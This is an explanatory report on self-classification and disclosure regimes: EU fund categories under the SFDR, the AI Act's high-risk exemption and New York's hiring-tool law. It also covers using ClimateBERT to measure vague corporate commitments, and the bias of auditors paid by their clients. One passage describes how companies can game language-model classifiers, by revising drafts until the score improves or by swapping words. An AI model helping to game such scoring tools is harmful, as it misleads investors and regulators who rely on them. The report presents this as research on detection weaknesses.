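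Morningstar counted 307 funds that moved from Article 9 to Article 8 in the fourth quarter of 2022. They held €175 billion, or 40% of the money in Article 9 funds. A later Morningstar article, *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates* (2023), valued the same funds at €170.1 billion. *Market Insights #12*, from the European fund industry's trade association, EFAMA, also gives Morningstar's figures for the previous quarter, which show a second movement in the opposite direction.

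| Period | Funds moving down from Article 9 to 8 | Funds moving up from Article 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2022 | 41 | 315 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 307 | 85 |
| Early 2023 | About 12 | More than 260 |

The early 2023 figures come from Morningstar's next review. Over the whole period, roughly 360 funds left the highest class and more than 660 left the lowest.

The downgrades show that a large share of funds in the highest class were there because of their managers' own reading of Article 9, and that many managers gave up this reading once they had to defend it in detail. They do not prove that the managers had been dishonest, since the rule was unclear and a manager could have read it differently in good faith in early 2021.

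### The answer of April 2023

The supervisors had also asked the Commission what counts as a sustainable investment. Mondaq's *European Commission Responds to ESAs Questions on the Interpretation of SFDR* sets out the SFDR's three-part definition. The investment must be in an economic activity that contributes to an environmental or social objective, it must not significantly harm any such objective, and the company must follow good governance practices. When only one of a company's activities contributed to an objective, some managers counted the whole company as a sustainable investment and others counted only part of it.

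In April 2023 the Commission replied that managers could measure sustainable investment at the level of the whole company, and that the SFDR does not prescribe a single method (Mondaq's *European Commission Responds to ESAs Questions on SFDR*). An Article 9 fund still had to hold only sustainable investments, but its manager had wide freedom to decide which investments qualified.

A hypothetical fund illustrates the effect of that freedom. It invests €25 million in each of four companies, which earn 90%, 50%, 20% and 10% of their revenue from activities that contribute to an environmental objective. All four pass the tests on harm and governance.

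| Manager's method | Sustainable share of the fund |
|---|---|
| Count only the contributing part of each company | 42.5% |
| Count the whole company if at least half its revenue contributes | 50% |
| Count the whole company if at least a tenth of its revenue contributes | 100% |

Only the last method makes the fund eligible for Article 9, even though the fund owns the same shares in all three cases. Morningstar concluded that the wave of downgrades was probably over and that some managers might now reverse theirs.

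### What changed in the portfolios

A manager can move a fund from Article 9 to Article 8 by amending its prospectus, without selling any shares. Morningstar counts these changes of status, so its figures don't show how many managers also changed what their funds held.

Index funds are the clearest case of only the label changing. An index fund buys whatever its index contains, so reclassifying it doesn't change its holdings unless the manager also switches indexes. Kenway reported that index funds' share of the Article 9 market shrank during the downgrades. In April 2023, the Commission decided that funds tracking the EU's official climate benchmarks did have a sustainable investment objective, as Mondaq's *Commission Publishes 3rd SFDR Q&A* records. So a manager could have moved such a fund down a class in December and back up in May without changing how it picked shares.

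Some other managers may have changed their holdings to stay in Article 9. Morningstar found in early 2023 that almost all the remaining Article 9 funds reported a target of at least 70% sustainable investments, with the rest in cash and hedging instruments. But the average would also have risen if weaker funds had left the class or if managers had adopted a looser definition of sustainable investment, so the figures don't show whether managers changed their holdings.

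### Rules for fund names

ESMA addressed the problem by setting conditions on fund names. Under its May 2024 guidelines, a fund with a term such as "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to meet its stated environmental or social aims. The fund also has to exclude certain companies, which for most environmental terms include any that earn 10% or more of their revenue from oil. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

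Hundreds of funds changed their names around the deadline. A manager with oil shares in a "sustainable" fund could sell the shares or drop the word, and either choice made the name more accurate. Only selling the shares changed the portfolio, so counting renamed funds is no better a way to measure changes in investment than counting downgrades.

Outsiders can check the guidelines' exclusions more easily than the 80% threshold. Anyone with a list of the fund's holdings and the companies' accounts can test the exclusions, but the threshold depends on aims that the manager wrote.

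### Categories with minimum criteria

On 20 November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace Articles 8 and 9 with three categories, which a fund could join only by meeting set criteria. The proposal would also remove the concept of "sustainable investment", which had caused much trouble, according to Dillon Eustace's *European Commission Announces Overhaul Of SFDR Regime* (2025). The law firm expected that some existing ESG funds would have to change to qualify.

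Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026. William Fry's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) describes the categories as follows:

- Sustainable, for funds that contribute to sustainability goals
- Transition, for funds that invest in companies or projects on a credible path away from unsustainable activities
- ESG Basics, for funds that take account of ESG factors but do not meet the stricter requirements of the other two

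A fund in any category must invest at least 70% of its money in line with the relevant strategy and exclude certain harmful activities. Funds outside the categories may not use sustainability terms in their names or marketing. Loyens & Loeff's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) noted on 4 December that the final text was still to come. The rules will apply two years after that text is adopted and published, so Articles 8 and 9 will remain in use until at least late 2028.

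Several exceptions weaken the 70% threshold. A Sustainable fund automatically meets it by investing at least 20% in activities that satisfy the EU Taxonomy, the EU's official list of criteria for environmentally sustainable activities. The Commission had proposed 15%. A saver told that Sustainable funds must be 70% sustainable may therefore own one that qualified on 20% of its investments, although the exclusions still apply to the rest. Transition funds may count fossil fuel companies towards the 70% if each company spends at least 20% of its capital expenditure on Taxonomy activities, increases that share over time, and has a dated plan to cut its emissions. Managers of funds sold only to professional investors can opt out of the categories.

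These compromises are at least public, whereas under the old system each fund manager decided such questions alone, and savers had to read the fund's documents to find out how.

### Who should decide which class a product belongs to

Self-classification is quick and cheap, and it partly worked under the SFDR. After ESMA repeated the rule, managers corrected the labels of hundreds of funds without officials having to examine each one. But they acted only when a deadline for detailed disclosure was close, and the correction lost much of its meaning once the Commission left the central definition to them.

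Minimum criteria remove some of that freedom, but they also invite lobbying over each threshold, as the agreement of November 2026 shows. They encourage sellers to do just enough to qualify, because a fund at 70% gets the same label as one at 100%.

Prior approval of labels by an official or an accredited firm would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as prior approval of green claims. It would also need clear criteria, because an official approving Article 9 funds in 2022 would have faced the same vague definition as the fund managers.

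If a regulator created an official class of "human-reviewed" insurance, the definition of a review would matter more than the percentage required. Suppose the class required human review of 70% of the denials an AI proposes. The invented insurer's handlers click "approve" on all 100,000 proposed denials, open the file for 75,000 and spend at least five minutes on 40,000. The insurer would qualify if a review meant clicking "approve" or opening the file, but not if it meant spending at least five minutes on the case. If the insurer could choose the definition, it would have little reason to choose the five-minute one.

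A better entry requirement than any of these would be that the handlers catch a minimum share of planted errors in a test the insurer does not run itself. The insurer could then classify its own product if it published the result, and the regulator could inspect only insurers whose results looked doubtful. The EU's new fund categories set conditions for what a fund buys but include no comparable test of results, and a fund could meet every condition without affecting emissions.

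### Self-classification in the AI Act

AI companies will classify some of their own products under the EU's AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that develops the system, conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions, and is therefore not high-risk. The law firm Freshfields says this allows providers to "self-declare". Article 14's requirement of human oversight does not apply to systems that are not classed as high-risk.

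The July 2026 amendments kept four conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Meeting one of them is enough.

| Purpose of the system | Possible example from recruitment |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Turning CVs into structured data |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the language of a recruiter's finished report |
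| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment "without proper human review" | Flagging unusual rejections for a manager to reconsider |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

Three of the four conditions in Article 6 depend on a person making the real assessment before or after the system does its work, so a provider has a reason to overstate the human role. The article does not define "proper" human review.

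One exception limits this considerably. A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance would almost certainly fall under this exception, even if a recruiter checked the ranking carefully.

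The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, published on 19 May 2026, state that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that providers must interpret the four conditions narrowly and cannot use them for one part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. But Wilson Sonsini notes that human involvement can still be a sign that one of the conditions applies. The guidelines are not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

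The fourth condition looks the easiest to interpret too broadly. Using AI to summarise applications for a recruiter could count as preparation, yet a recruiter who reads only the summaries will reject people because of what the AI left out. The provider assesses the system before it goes on the market, when it knows the system's purpose but not how recruiters in a hurry will use it.

### What providers must document and register

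A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system and give the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the final law kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, or a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider still has to name itself and the system, describe the system's purpose, and state which of the four conditions it relies on. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that a provider had called its tool "preparatory" but not why.

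Even the shorter entry is useful. Morningstar could count the SFDR downgrades only because each fund's status was public, and researchers could use the database in the same way once the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027. They could look for providers that classify very similar products differently, or for sudden changes in classification after a new interpretation of the rules.

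Fund managers wanted the highest class because it attracted investors, although fear of greenwashing accusations gave them some reason to leave it. AI providers, by contrast, have a reason to want the lower class, since it spares them the cost of the high-risk requirements. Their customers may want it too, because companies that use high-risk systems have duties of their own. Neither providers nor customers are likely to complain about a wrong exemption, so authorities would have to look for it themselves.

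The invented insurer would not need the exemption for its home and motor claims, because Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health policies. If the insurer also used AI to score health insurance applicants, the exception for profiling would almost certainly keep that system in the high-risk class.

### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

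Employers can avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, in a similar way. The law requires an annual independent bias audit of any "automated employment decision tool", but it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement.

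The law therefore does not cover an employer that weights the AI's score at 40%, the interview at 40% and experience at 20%. If the score counted for 45% and the interview for 35%, the employer would need an audit. Applicants cannot see these weights, and recruiters may not know how much the score affects their opinion of a candidate.

An employer that decides the law does not cover its tool does not have to register the tool or publish its reasons. Few employers have published audits under the law, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking it and how many have decided it does not apply to them.

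## Reading company reports for vague and selective disclosure

Companies can publish an account of their AI oversight and still tell readers very little. They may make commitments too vague to check, which researchers call cheap talk, or cherry-pick, reporting harmless items and leaving out the ones that matter. Nobody can read thousands of annual reports closely enough to measure either practice, so researchers use software. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke built ClimateBERT, a language model for climate text, and used it to study both practices.

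### How ClimateBERT sorts paragraphs

*ClimateBert* (2021) describes a general language model trained further on more than two million climate-related paragraphs, about half from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. This taught the model the vocabulary of the subject but not how to judge a promise. To teach it that, people labelled example paragraphs by hand, and the researchers trained the model to reproduce their labels.

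Two of the labels make up the cheap-talk index. A paragraph is a commitment if it contains a target for the future or an action the company has already taken. It is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets", in the definition quoted by the investment magazine IPE. For each report, the team then calculated:

cheap-talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

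Even specialists disagree about what the first label covers. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026), which tests newer models on the same paragraphs, describes it as separating pledges from measures already carried out. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tools, describes it as covering both, and *Climate-Eval* (2025) similarly includes planned and ongoing actions. If the label covers pledges as well as measures already carried out, a low index does not show that a company has done anything yet.

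Suppose the invented insurer's annual report has ten paragraphs about AI, each reduced here to its main sentence.

| | Paragraph | Commitment? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is changing insurance around the world. | No | |
| 2 | We are committed to using AI responsibly. | Yes | No |
| 3 | Our board's risk committee regularly reviews our use of AI. | Yes | No |
| 4 | In 2026 our handlers opened the full file on all 100,000 denials the AI proposed. | Yes | Yes |
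| 5 | Customers expect fast decisions. | No | |
| 6 | We keep people at the heart of every claim. | Yes | No |
| 7 | We planted 200 wrong denials among the files, and handlers caught 130. | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | We will keep strengthening human oversight. | Yes | No |
| 9 | New EU rules on AI will apply from December 2027. | No | |
| 10 | We will hire four more claims handlers by June 2027. | Yes | Yes |

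Seven paragraphs are commitments and four of those are non-specific, so the index is 4/7, or 57%. Paragraph 3 is borderline, and a coder who counted it as specific because it names the committee would get 3/7, or 43%.

If the insurer deleted its test result, the index would rise to 4/6, or 67%, so the insurer gets a better (lower) score by publishing an unflattering figure. But it could also lower the index to 4/10, or 40%, by adding three precise paragraphs about trivial matters, such as how many employees watched a training video. The index would stay the same if paragraph 4 were false.

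### What supporters of the climate task force reported

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by international financial regulators, published voluntary recommendations in 2017 in four categories: governance, risk management, strategy, and metrics and targets. A company can satisfy the first two largely by describing its committees and procedures. Investors can learn more about how much the company stands to lose by reading what it discloses about strategy and metrics.

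*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022) used ClimateBERT to sort text from annual reports into these categories. It covered 818 companies that had publicly backed the recommendations and used their reports from 2015 to 2020, so the researchers could see what the companies disclosed beforehand. In a summary for investors, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold report that climate disclosure grew by only about 1.9 percentage points between the launch of the recommendations and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets remained particularly low in every sector except energy and utilities. The researchers concluded that companies had cherry-picked the least consequential categories and might only have rearranged information they already published.

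The task force had estimated a rise of 6.0 percentage points, but it had checked whether companies made each disclosure, while ClimateBERT measured how much of the report was about it. Energy companies and utilities may be an exception because they face large climate risks, whereas a software company may have little to report about its climate strategy. Sector averages cannot distinguish companies with nothing to report from companies that left something out.

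In France, where large financial institutions have had to report climate risks since 2016, companies disclosed more, especially about strategy and metrics. Bingler and her co-authors took this as support for compulsory reporting, though France may differ from other countries in other ways. After their next study, they warned that even compulsory TCFD reports would be too imprecise for investors without further standards and guidance.

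AI disclosure shows a similar drop-off. The AI Company Data Initiative found that far more companies reported board oversight than a policy of human oversight.

### Cheap talk, emissions and bad press

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues' *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (2024) then applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World, a global stock index. Commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, while non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones, according to Bingler and colleagues' summary. Financial companies increased their commitments by more than 150%.

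The link between cheap talk and emissions is less solid than the study's title suggests. In regressions that Bingler and colleagues presented in slides, the cheap talk index had no significant relationship with emissions growth over the full decade. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster, but total emissions include those of suppliers and customers, which data providers often have to estimate. For emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, the relationship was significant in only one of two versions of the model.

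Companies with more news coverage of environmental incidents also scored higher on the index of vague commitments in the same year, and a high score was associated with more such coverage a year later. Companies might respond to scandals with vague promises, or vague promises might be a sign of poor management, and the regressions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Companies that supported the TCFD had an index 3 to 4 percentage points higher than comparable companies in the main models. The index was about 4 to 6 points lower at companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a group of large investors that assigns a member to press each of about 170 heavy emitters. Supporting the TCFD is voluntary, but the investors choose which companies to target, so the lower index cannot be explained by honest companies volunteering. Other pressures on heavy emitters could still explain part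 of the difference. For AI oversight, the result suggests that an investor who keeps asking an insurer for its catch rate may achieve more than a framework the insurer can sign.

### Checkbox reporting

Checkbox reporting means filling in every part of a template without giving readers useful information. Long templates encourage this because each question takes time to answer, and a blank space attracts more attention than a bland answer. Questions about whether a policy or committee exists are the easiest to answer, because staff can write one paragraph and reuse it every year. Reporting results requires new data and may embarrass the company.

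The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) was the most ambitious template of this kind. As adopted in 2022, it was expected to cover about 50,000 companies. Its standards contained more than 1,000 possible data points, from tonnes of emissions to descriptions of policies. Companies could omit many of these if they judged a topic immaterial, but they had to consider both how sustainability issues affected their finances and how they affected people and the environment.

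The EU then scaled back the directive. In April 2025 it gave two more years to most companies that had not yet started reporting. In December 2025 EFRAG, which drafts the reporting standards, proposed removing 61% of the mandatory data points. Amendments adopted in February 2026 limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which excluded most of those originally covered.

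A shorter template should leave less room for boilerplate, but the choice of questions matters more than their number. If a regulator stopped requiring figures but kept the descriptions of policy, reports would become shorter and vaguer. Requiring fewer companies to report does not reduce boilerplate in the remaining reports.

The voluntary Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, the main international template for AI, has had the same problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Unmitigated?* that 24 organisations took part in the first round, and that reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare or verify. A second version, released in May 2026, replaced open questions with structured ones. It still has no question about which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses each risk, so a company could complete it without naming any of its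 own risks.

### What the software gets wrong

Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found no dataset of *proven* greenwashing. Without one, researchers can test whether a tool agrees with human labels, but not what share of greenwashers it catches. Calamai and colleagues suggest building one from court rulings, regulators' decisions and investigative journalism.

The human labels are also unreliable. When several people labelled the same paragraphs as specific or non-specific, their agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ClimateBERT's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 77% on this task, compared with 75% for a much simpler method based on word counts. It scored 99% on the far easier task of recognising whether a paragraph is about climate at all. Averaging the cheap-talk index over thousands of reports can still reveal a trend if the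 errors are mostly random, but a single company's index is too unreliable to justify fining or praising it.

A model trained on some topics may also fail on others. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,004 statements from the sustainability reports of companies listed in Singapore and labelled the company's action on each topic as implemented, planned or indeterminate. Most of the models trained for the study scored 14 to 24 points lower on topics missing from the training data. General-purpose models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored only slightly lower on new topics, but all of them scored below the best trained model. The general-purpose models tended to mistake cautious wording for a definite plan, and general remarks for something the company itself had done.

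Moving from waste and emissions to human oversight of AI is a bigger change of topic than any in that experiment. Newer general-purpose models will probably do better, but anyone using one to score oversight disclosures should first compare its answers with human labels on paragraphs about AI oversight.

Research by Cao and others, cited in Bingler and colleagues' slides, shows that companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to read it. Bingler and colleagues use this to argue against simple keyword searches, but language models are vulnerable too. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) notes that the ClimateBERT classifiers are available online, so a company could run a draft through them and add numbers until the score improved. In one experiment described in Calamai's survey, swapping words was enough to mislead a classifier that identified green claims in tweets.

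### What large companies write about AI risks

Saeri and colleagues, mostly at the research group MIT FutureTech, measured selective disclosure about AI directly. They collected 539 public documents, mostly in early 2026, for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. An AI model searched the documents for 24 kinds of AI risk, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company. Any statement recognising that a risk existed or was relevant counted as an acknowledgement, even if the company described no response.

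Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The team estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%. Among the top 100, 71 described at least one safeguard but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging a risk. Only six acknowledged overreliance on AI or its unsafe use, the category closest to automation bias.

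Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged the risk of misalignment, or AI acting against the goals of its designers or users. Experts in a companion survey considered developers highly responsible for addressing AI risks in general, so the gap resembles the TCFD supporters' preference for less consequential topics.

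It could also have other causes. The team excluded model cards, the technical documents that developers publish about individual models, where they might naturally discuss misalignment. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded. Discrimination has been illegal in many countries for decades, so company lawyers know they need to mention it, while misalignment is a newer idea with no comparable body of law.

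Of the 100 companies, 35 acknowledged the risk of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which experts ranked among the five most severe. Cyberattacks can also hurt the company itself, which fits the team's suggestion that companies report threats to their own finances and neglect threats to the public. None of the 100 acknowledged that competition between developers could lead them to release unsafe systems.

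The study shows that disclosure is selective, but calling it cherry-picking requires evidence that a company knew about a risk and left it out. Model cards, which the study excluded, could provide such evidence. If a developer tests its models for misalignment and publishes the results for engineers, but omits the risk from its annual report, it has at least decided that investors do not need to read about it.

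### Coding a paragraph about human oversight

A reader can code an oversight paragraph by hand with six questions, the second of which uses the labels from Ong's team. The example is from Intel's 2024 document "Responsible AI", which Saeri and colleagues reproduce. Intel states that "Human oversight is key to minimising the risk of Generative AI", then explains that models can repeat biases in their training data and that people can manipulate them into producing misinformation and phishing emails.

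| Question | Intel's passage |
|---|---|
| Is this about the company's own conduct? | No, it is about generative AI in general |
| Is the oversight implemented, planned or indeterminate? | Indeterminate |
| Which decisions does a person review? | No answer |
| What can that person change or stop? | No answer |
| What results has the review produced? | No answer |
| Which risks should the review reduce? | Bias, misinformation and phishing |

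The passage answers only the last question. Saeri's team still counted it, correctly under their definition, as acknowledging the risks of discrimination and fraud. It probably wouldn't affect the cheap-talk index, because it contains neither a target nor an action. A company could therefore fill a report with similar sentences and improve its record on risk acknowledgement without raising its cheap-talk score.

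Coders should read the whole document before scoring a company, since details missing from one passage may appear elsewhere. Two people should code each paragraph independently and publish how often they agreed.

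## Why auditors paid by the audited company approve overstated claims

The insurer's annual report cannot show whether its handlers opened 100,000 files. Someone has to check the logs, usually an audit firm that the insurer chooses and pays. Carbon offset developers have also chosen and paid their own auditors for about 20 years, and those auditors approved the inflated forest baselines.

### Ninety-five overstated projects

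Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, examined whether a few careless auditors were to blame for overstated carbon credits. Their paper *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025) covers 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice farming and cookstove distribution that were already known to have seriously overstated their credits. According to the researchers' summary in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, auditors had carried out 305 audits of these projects, and 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors had worked on at least one project. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) gives the share as 64% of the approved auditors still active in December 2024.

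Verra replied that the researchers had picked the 95 projects, less than 4% of the 2,485 on its register, because they had failed. Coglianese and Giles agree that their sample is not representative, and say they only wanted to see whether the failures came from a few firms.

The sample also excludes projects that auditors turned away, because Verra registers a project only after an auditor approves it. Every overstated project on the register was therefore approved by an auditor, however good auditors are in general. Without the rejected projects, the study can't show what share of bad projects auditors catch. It also can't show that the method of payment caused the failures, because it has no comparison group of auditors paid by someone else. It does suggest that expelling one or two bad firms would not have solved the problem.

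Verra disputes even that, saying that four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with problems. Both counts can be right, since the 21 includes each firm once, whether it worked on one project or 30. But the four firms' large share of the problem validations is evidence against them only if they did a smaller share of Verra's other validations, and Verra didn't give that figure.

Verra also blames some failures on the developers. The cookstove company C-Quest Capital disclosed in 2024 that its former chief executive had allegedly committed fraud, and federal prosecutors have charged him. A dishonest developer can deceive a competent auditor, but buyers rely on audits partly to protect them from dishonest sellers. In the rice projects, Verra had concerns about the auditors' work and suspended four firms involved in 37 projects.

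### Fear of losing the client

Giles argues in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that auditors compete for developers' business and know that a firm that rejects most of a project's credits is unlikely to work for that developer again, so developers do not need to threaten them. Four auditors approved the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved. Giles says all four were still in business in 2025.

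Verra could counter this pressure by punishing lenient auditors. Its staff review every audit, and in 2024 it introduced a scorecard that can lead to an auditor's suspension. But Verra's fees rise with the number of credits a project claims. Buyers also want plentiful, cheap credits, so nobody in the transaction gains from a lower credit count.

Over a longer period they all lose. The voluntary offset market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2024, amid doubts about whether credits were real, but the auditors of the early projects had been paid long before then.

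Verra defends the arrangement by pointing out that companies also pay for their own financial audits and food safety inspections, and asks, "Who else would?" The registry could pay instead. Drilled, an environmental news site, describes a smaller registry, Isometric, that selects and pays the auditors itself and charges the buyers of credits. Giles sees this mainly as an admission by insiders that the conflict exists, and buyers who want cheap credits are not neutral either.

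### Bias that auditors do not notice

Auditors who never think about their next contract may still favour the client because of self-serving bias, an unconscious tendency to interpret evidence in a way that suits their own interests or those of the person they work for.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm. Each read five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This gap appeared even though the clients were imaginary and the participants had reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias",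 and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction.

In another of the team's experiments, 56 members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Afterwards, the agents privately estimated the company's value and could earn money by coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their estimate by only $130,000.

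Agents on a flat fee were also biased. The method of payment made no statistically significant difference, but the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing leading AI developers, recommends that an auditor's pay not depend on the result. This is sensible, but an auditor on a flat fee still knows who the client is and may hope to be hired again.

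*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that distance from the people harmed makes the bias worse, because people worry less about harming a statistical victim than someone they know. The insurer's auditor would spend days with the claims manager and probably never meet a policyholder.

King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, challenged the claim that auditor independence is impossible. In each of 44 pairs of students, one played a manager who could steal from an investor and the other played an auditor who had to guess how much the manager stole. Managers won the auditors' trust with friendly messages and a few rounds of good behaviour, then stole more. This misplaced trust disappeared when the auditors had met as a group beforehand and knew that whoever ended up with the largest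 damages would be named to the others.

Social pressure does not always help. In another experiment Giles describes, financial auditors became more biased towards the client when they had to explain their reasoning to a small board. A board that only asks for reasons may encourage auditors to build a better defence of what they already believe, whereas King's students risked embarrassment for being wrong. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

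### Many judgements, and a narrow task

The difference between 29% and 21% is modest, whereas many forest projects claimed several times the credits they had earned. But small biases can add up. Giles told Mongabay she had counted more than 100 judgements in one audit. If 100 judgements each raised the number of credits by 1%, and the increases compounded, the total would be 2.7 times the correct number. Real judgements do not all compound or lean in the same direction, but an auditor who found each one acceptable could still approve a badly inflated total.

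For the forest projects, the auditors' narrow task probably matters more than who pays them. Verra says an auditor's job is to determine whether a project has followed the rules, and the auditors' trade association says that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". If the rules let a developer choose a misleading reference area, even an independent auditor could confirm that the developer had followed them. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told Drilled that an audit is "effectively window dressing" when the methods are weak.

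Coglianese and Giles quote Verra as having said that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real. A buyer who believed this did not realize that the auditor had checked the procedure rather than the result.

Audits of AI can have the same defect. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes how Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, helped frame its auditors' questions. If the insurer asked an auditor only whether handlers had followed its review manual, and the manual said to click "approve" after reading the AI's summary, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

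### Evidence from factory audits

Clothing brands and other buyers have long used audits to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

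The study is much larger than the psychology experiments and covers real audits, but its data include only what auditors reported. Suppliers that pay for an audit might be better run, and a factory might have fixed its problems by the second visit. Telling lenient auditors from good factories requires a second, independent measurement, which other researchers obtained in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

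That explanation fits the results on training less well. It would mean that untrained teams had visited better factories, which is possible, but it seems more likely that they missed problems. Some audits therefore fail because the auditors lack skill, and changing who pays them would not fix that.

In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows were barred. RINA had relied on a local company for the inspection.

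Under SA8000 the factory normally hires the certifier, but one disaster cannot show whether the audit failed because of payment, poor training or deception by the factory. It does show that auditors can fail even on simple facts, such as whether a fire exit opens, which they can check without estimating an unobservable baseline.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors of sustainability reports offer two levels of assurance, and the names are easy to misread.

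| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interviews, comparisons of figures, a few checks of documents | Tests of the company's controls and larger samples of the underlying records |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong | In the auditor's opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects |
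| On the insurer's claim that handlers open every file | Asks managers how the review works and compares the reported total with the log | Draws a random sample of denials and checks when handlers opened each file, and for how long |

Reasonable assurance is the higher level, though not a guarantee. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires only limited assurance, and the 2026 amendments dropped a plan to raise the level later. An auditor giving limited assurance could easily miss the insurer's batch approvals, because the log's total would be correct.

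A higher level of assurance requires more work from the auditor, but it doesn't make the auditor more independent or broaden what the auditor checks. Verra's standard already required reasonable assurance for its projects. Even if an auditor gave reasonable assurance that the insurer's handlers opened every file, readers wouldn't learn how many wrong denials the handlers caught unless the published statement included that figure.

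### When approving an overstated claim pays

A simple model shows how the client's money can outweigh the risk of punishment. An auditor who cares only about money approves a claim it knows to be overstated when

*F* > *p* × *D*

where *F* is the future fees it would lose by refusing, *p* is the chance of being caught after approving, and *D* is the penalty if caught, including lost business from other clients.

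Suppose the insurer pays its auditor $50,000 a year and would keep the firm for another four years only if it approves the claim, so *F* is $200,000. If the chance of being caught is 5% and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty for approving is $50,000. The auditor is therefore $150,000 better off approving.

A reform can change any of the three quantities:

| Reform | Fees lost by refusing | Expected penalty for approving | Better choice for the auditor |
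|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | Approve |
| Reduce the future fees at stake | $40,000 | 5% × $1 million = $50,000 | Refuse |
| Raise the chance of being caught | $200,000 | 25% × $1 million = $250,000 | Refuse |
| Raise the penalty | $200,000 | 5% × $5 million = $250,000 | Refuse |

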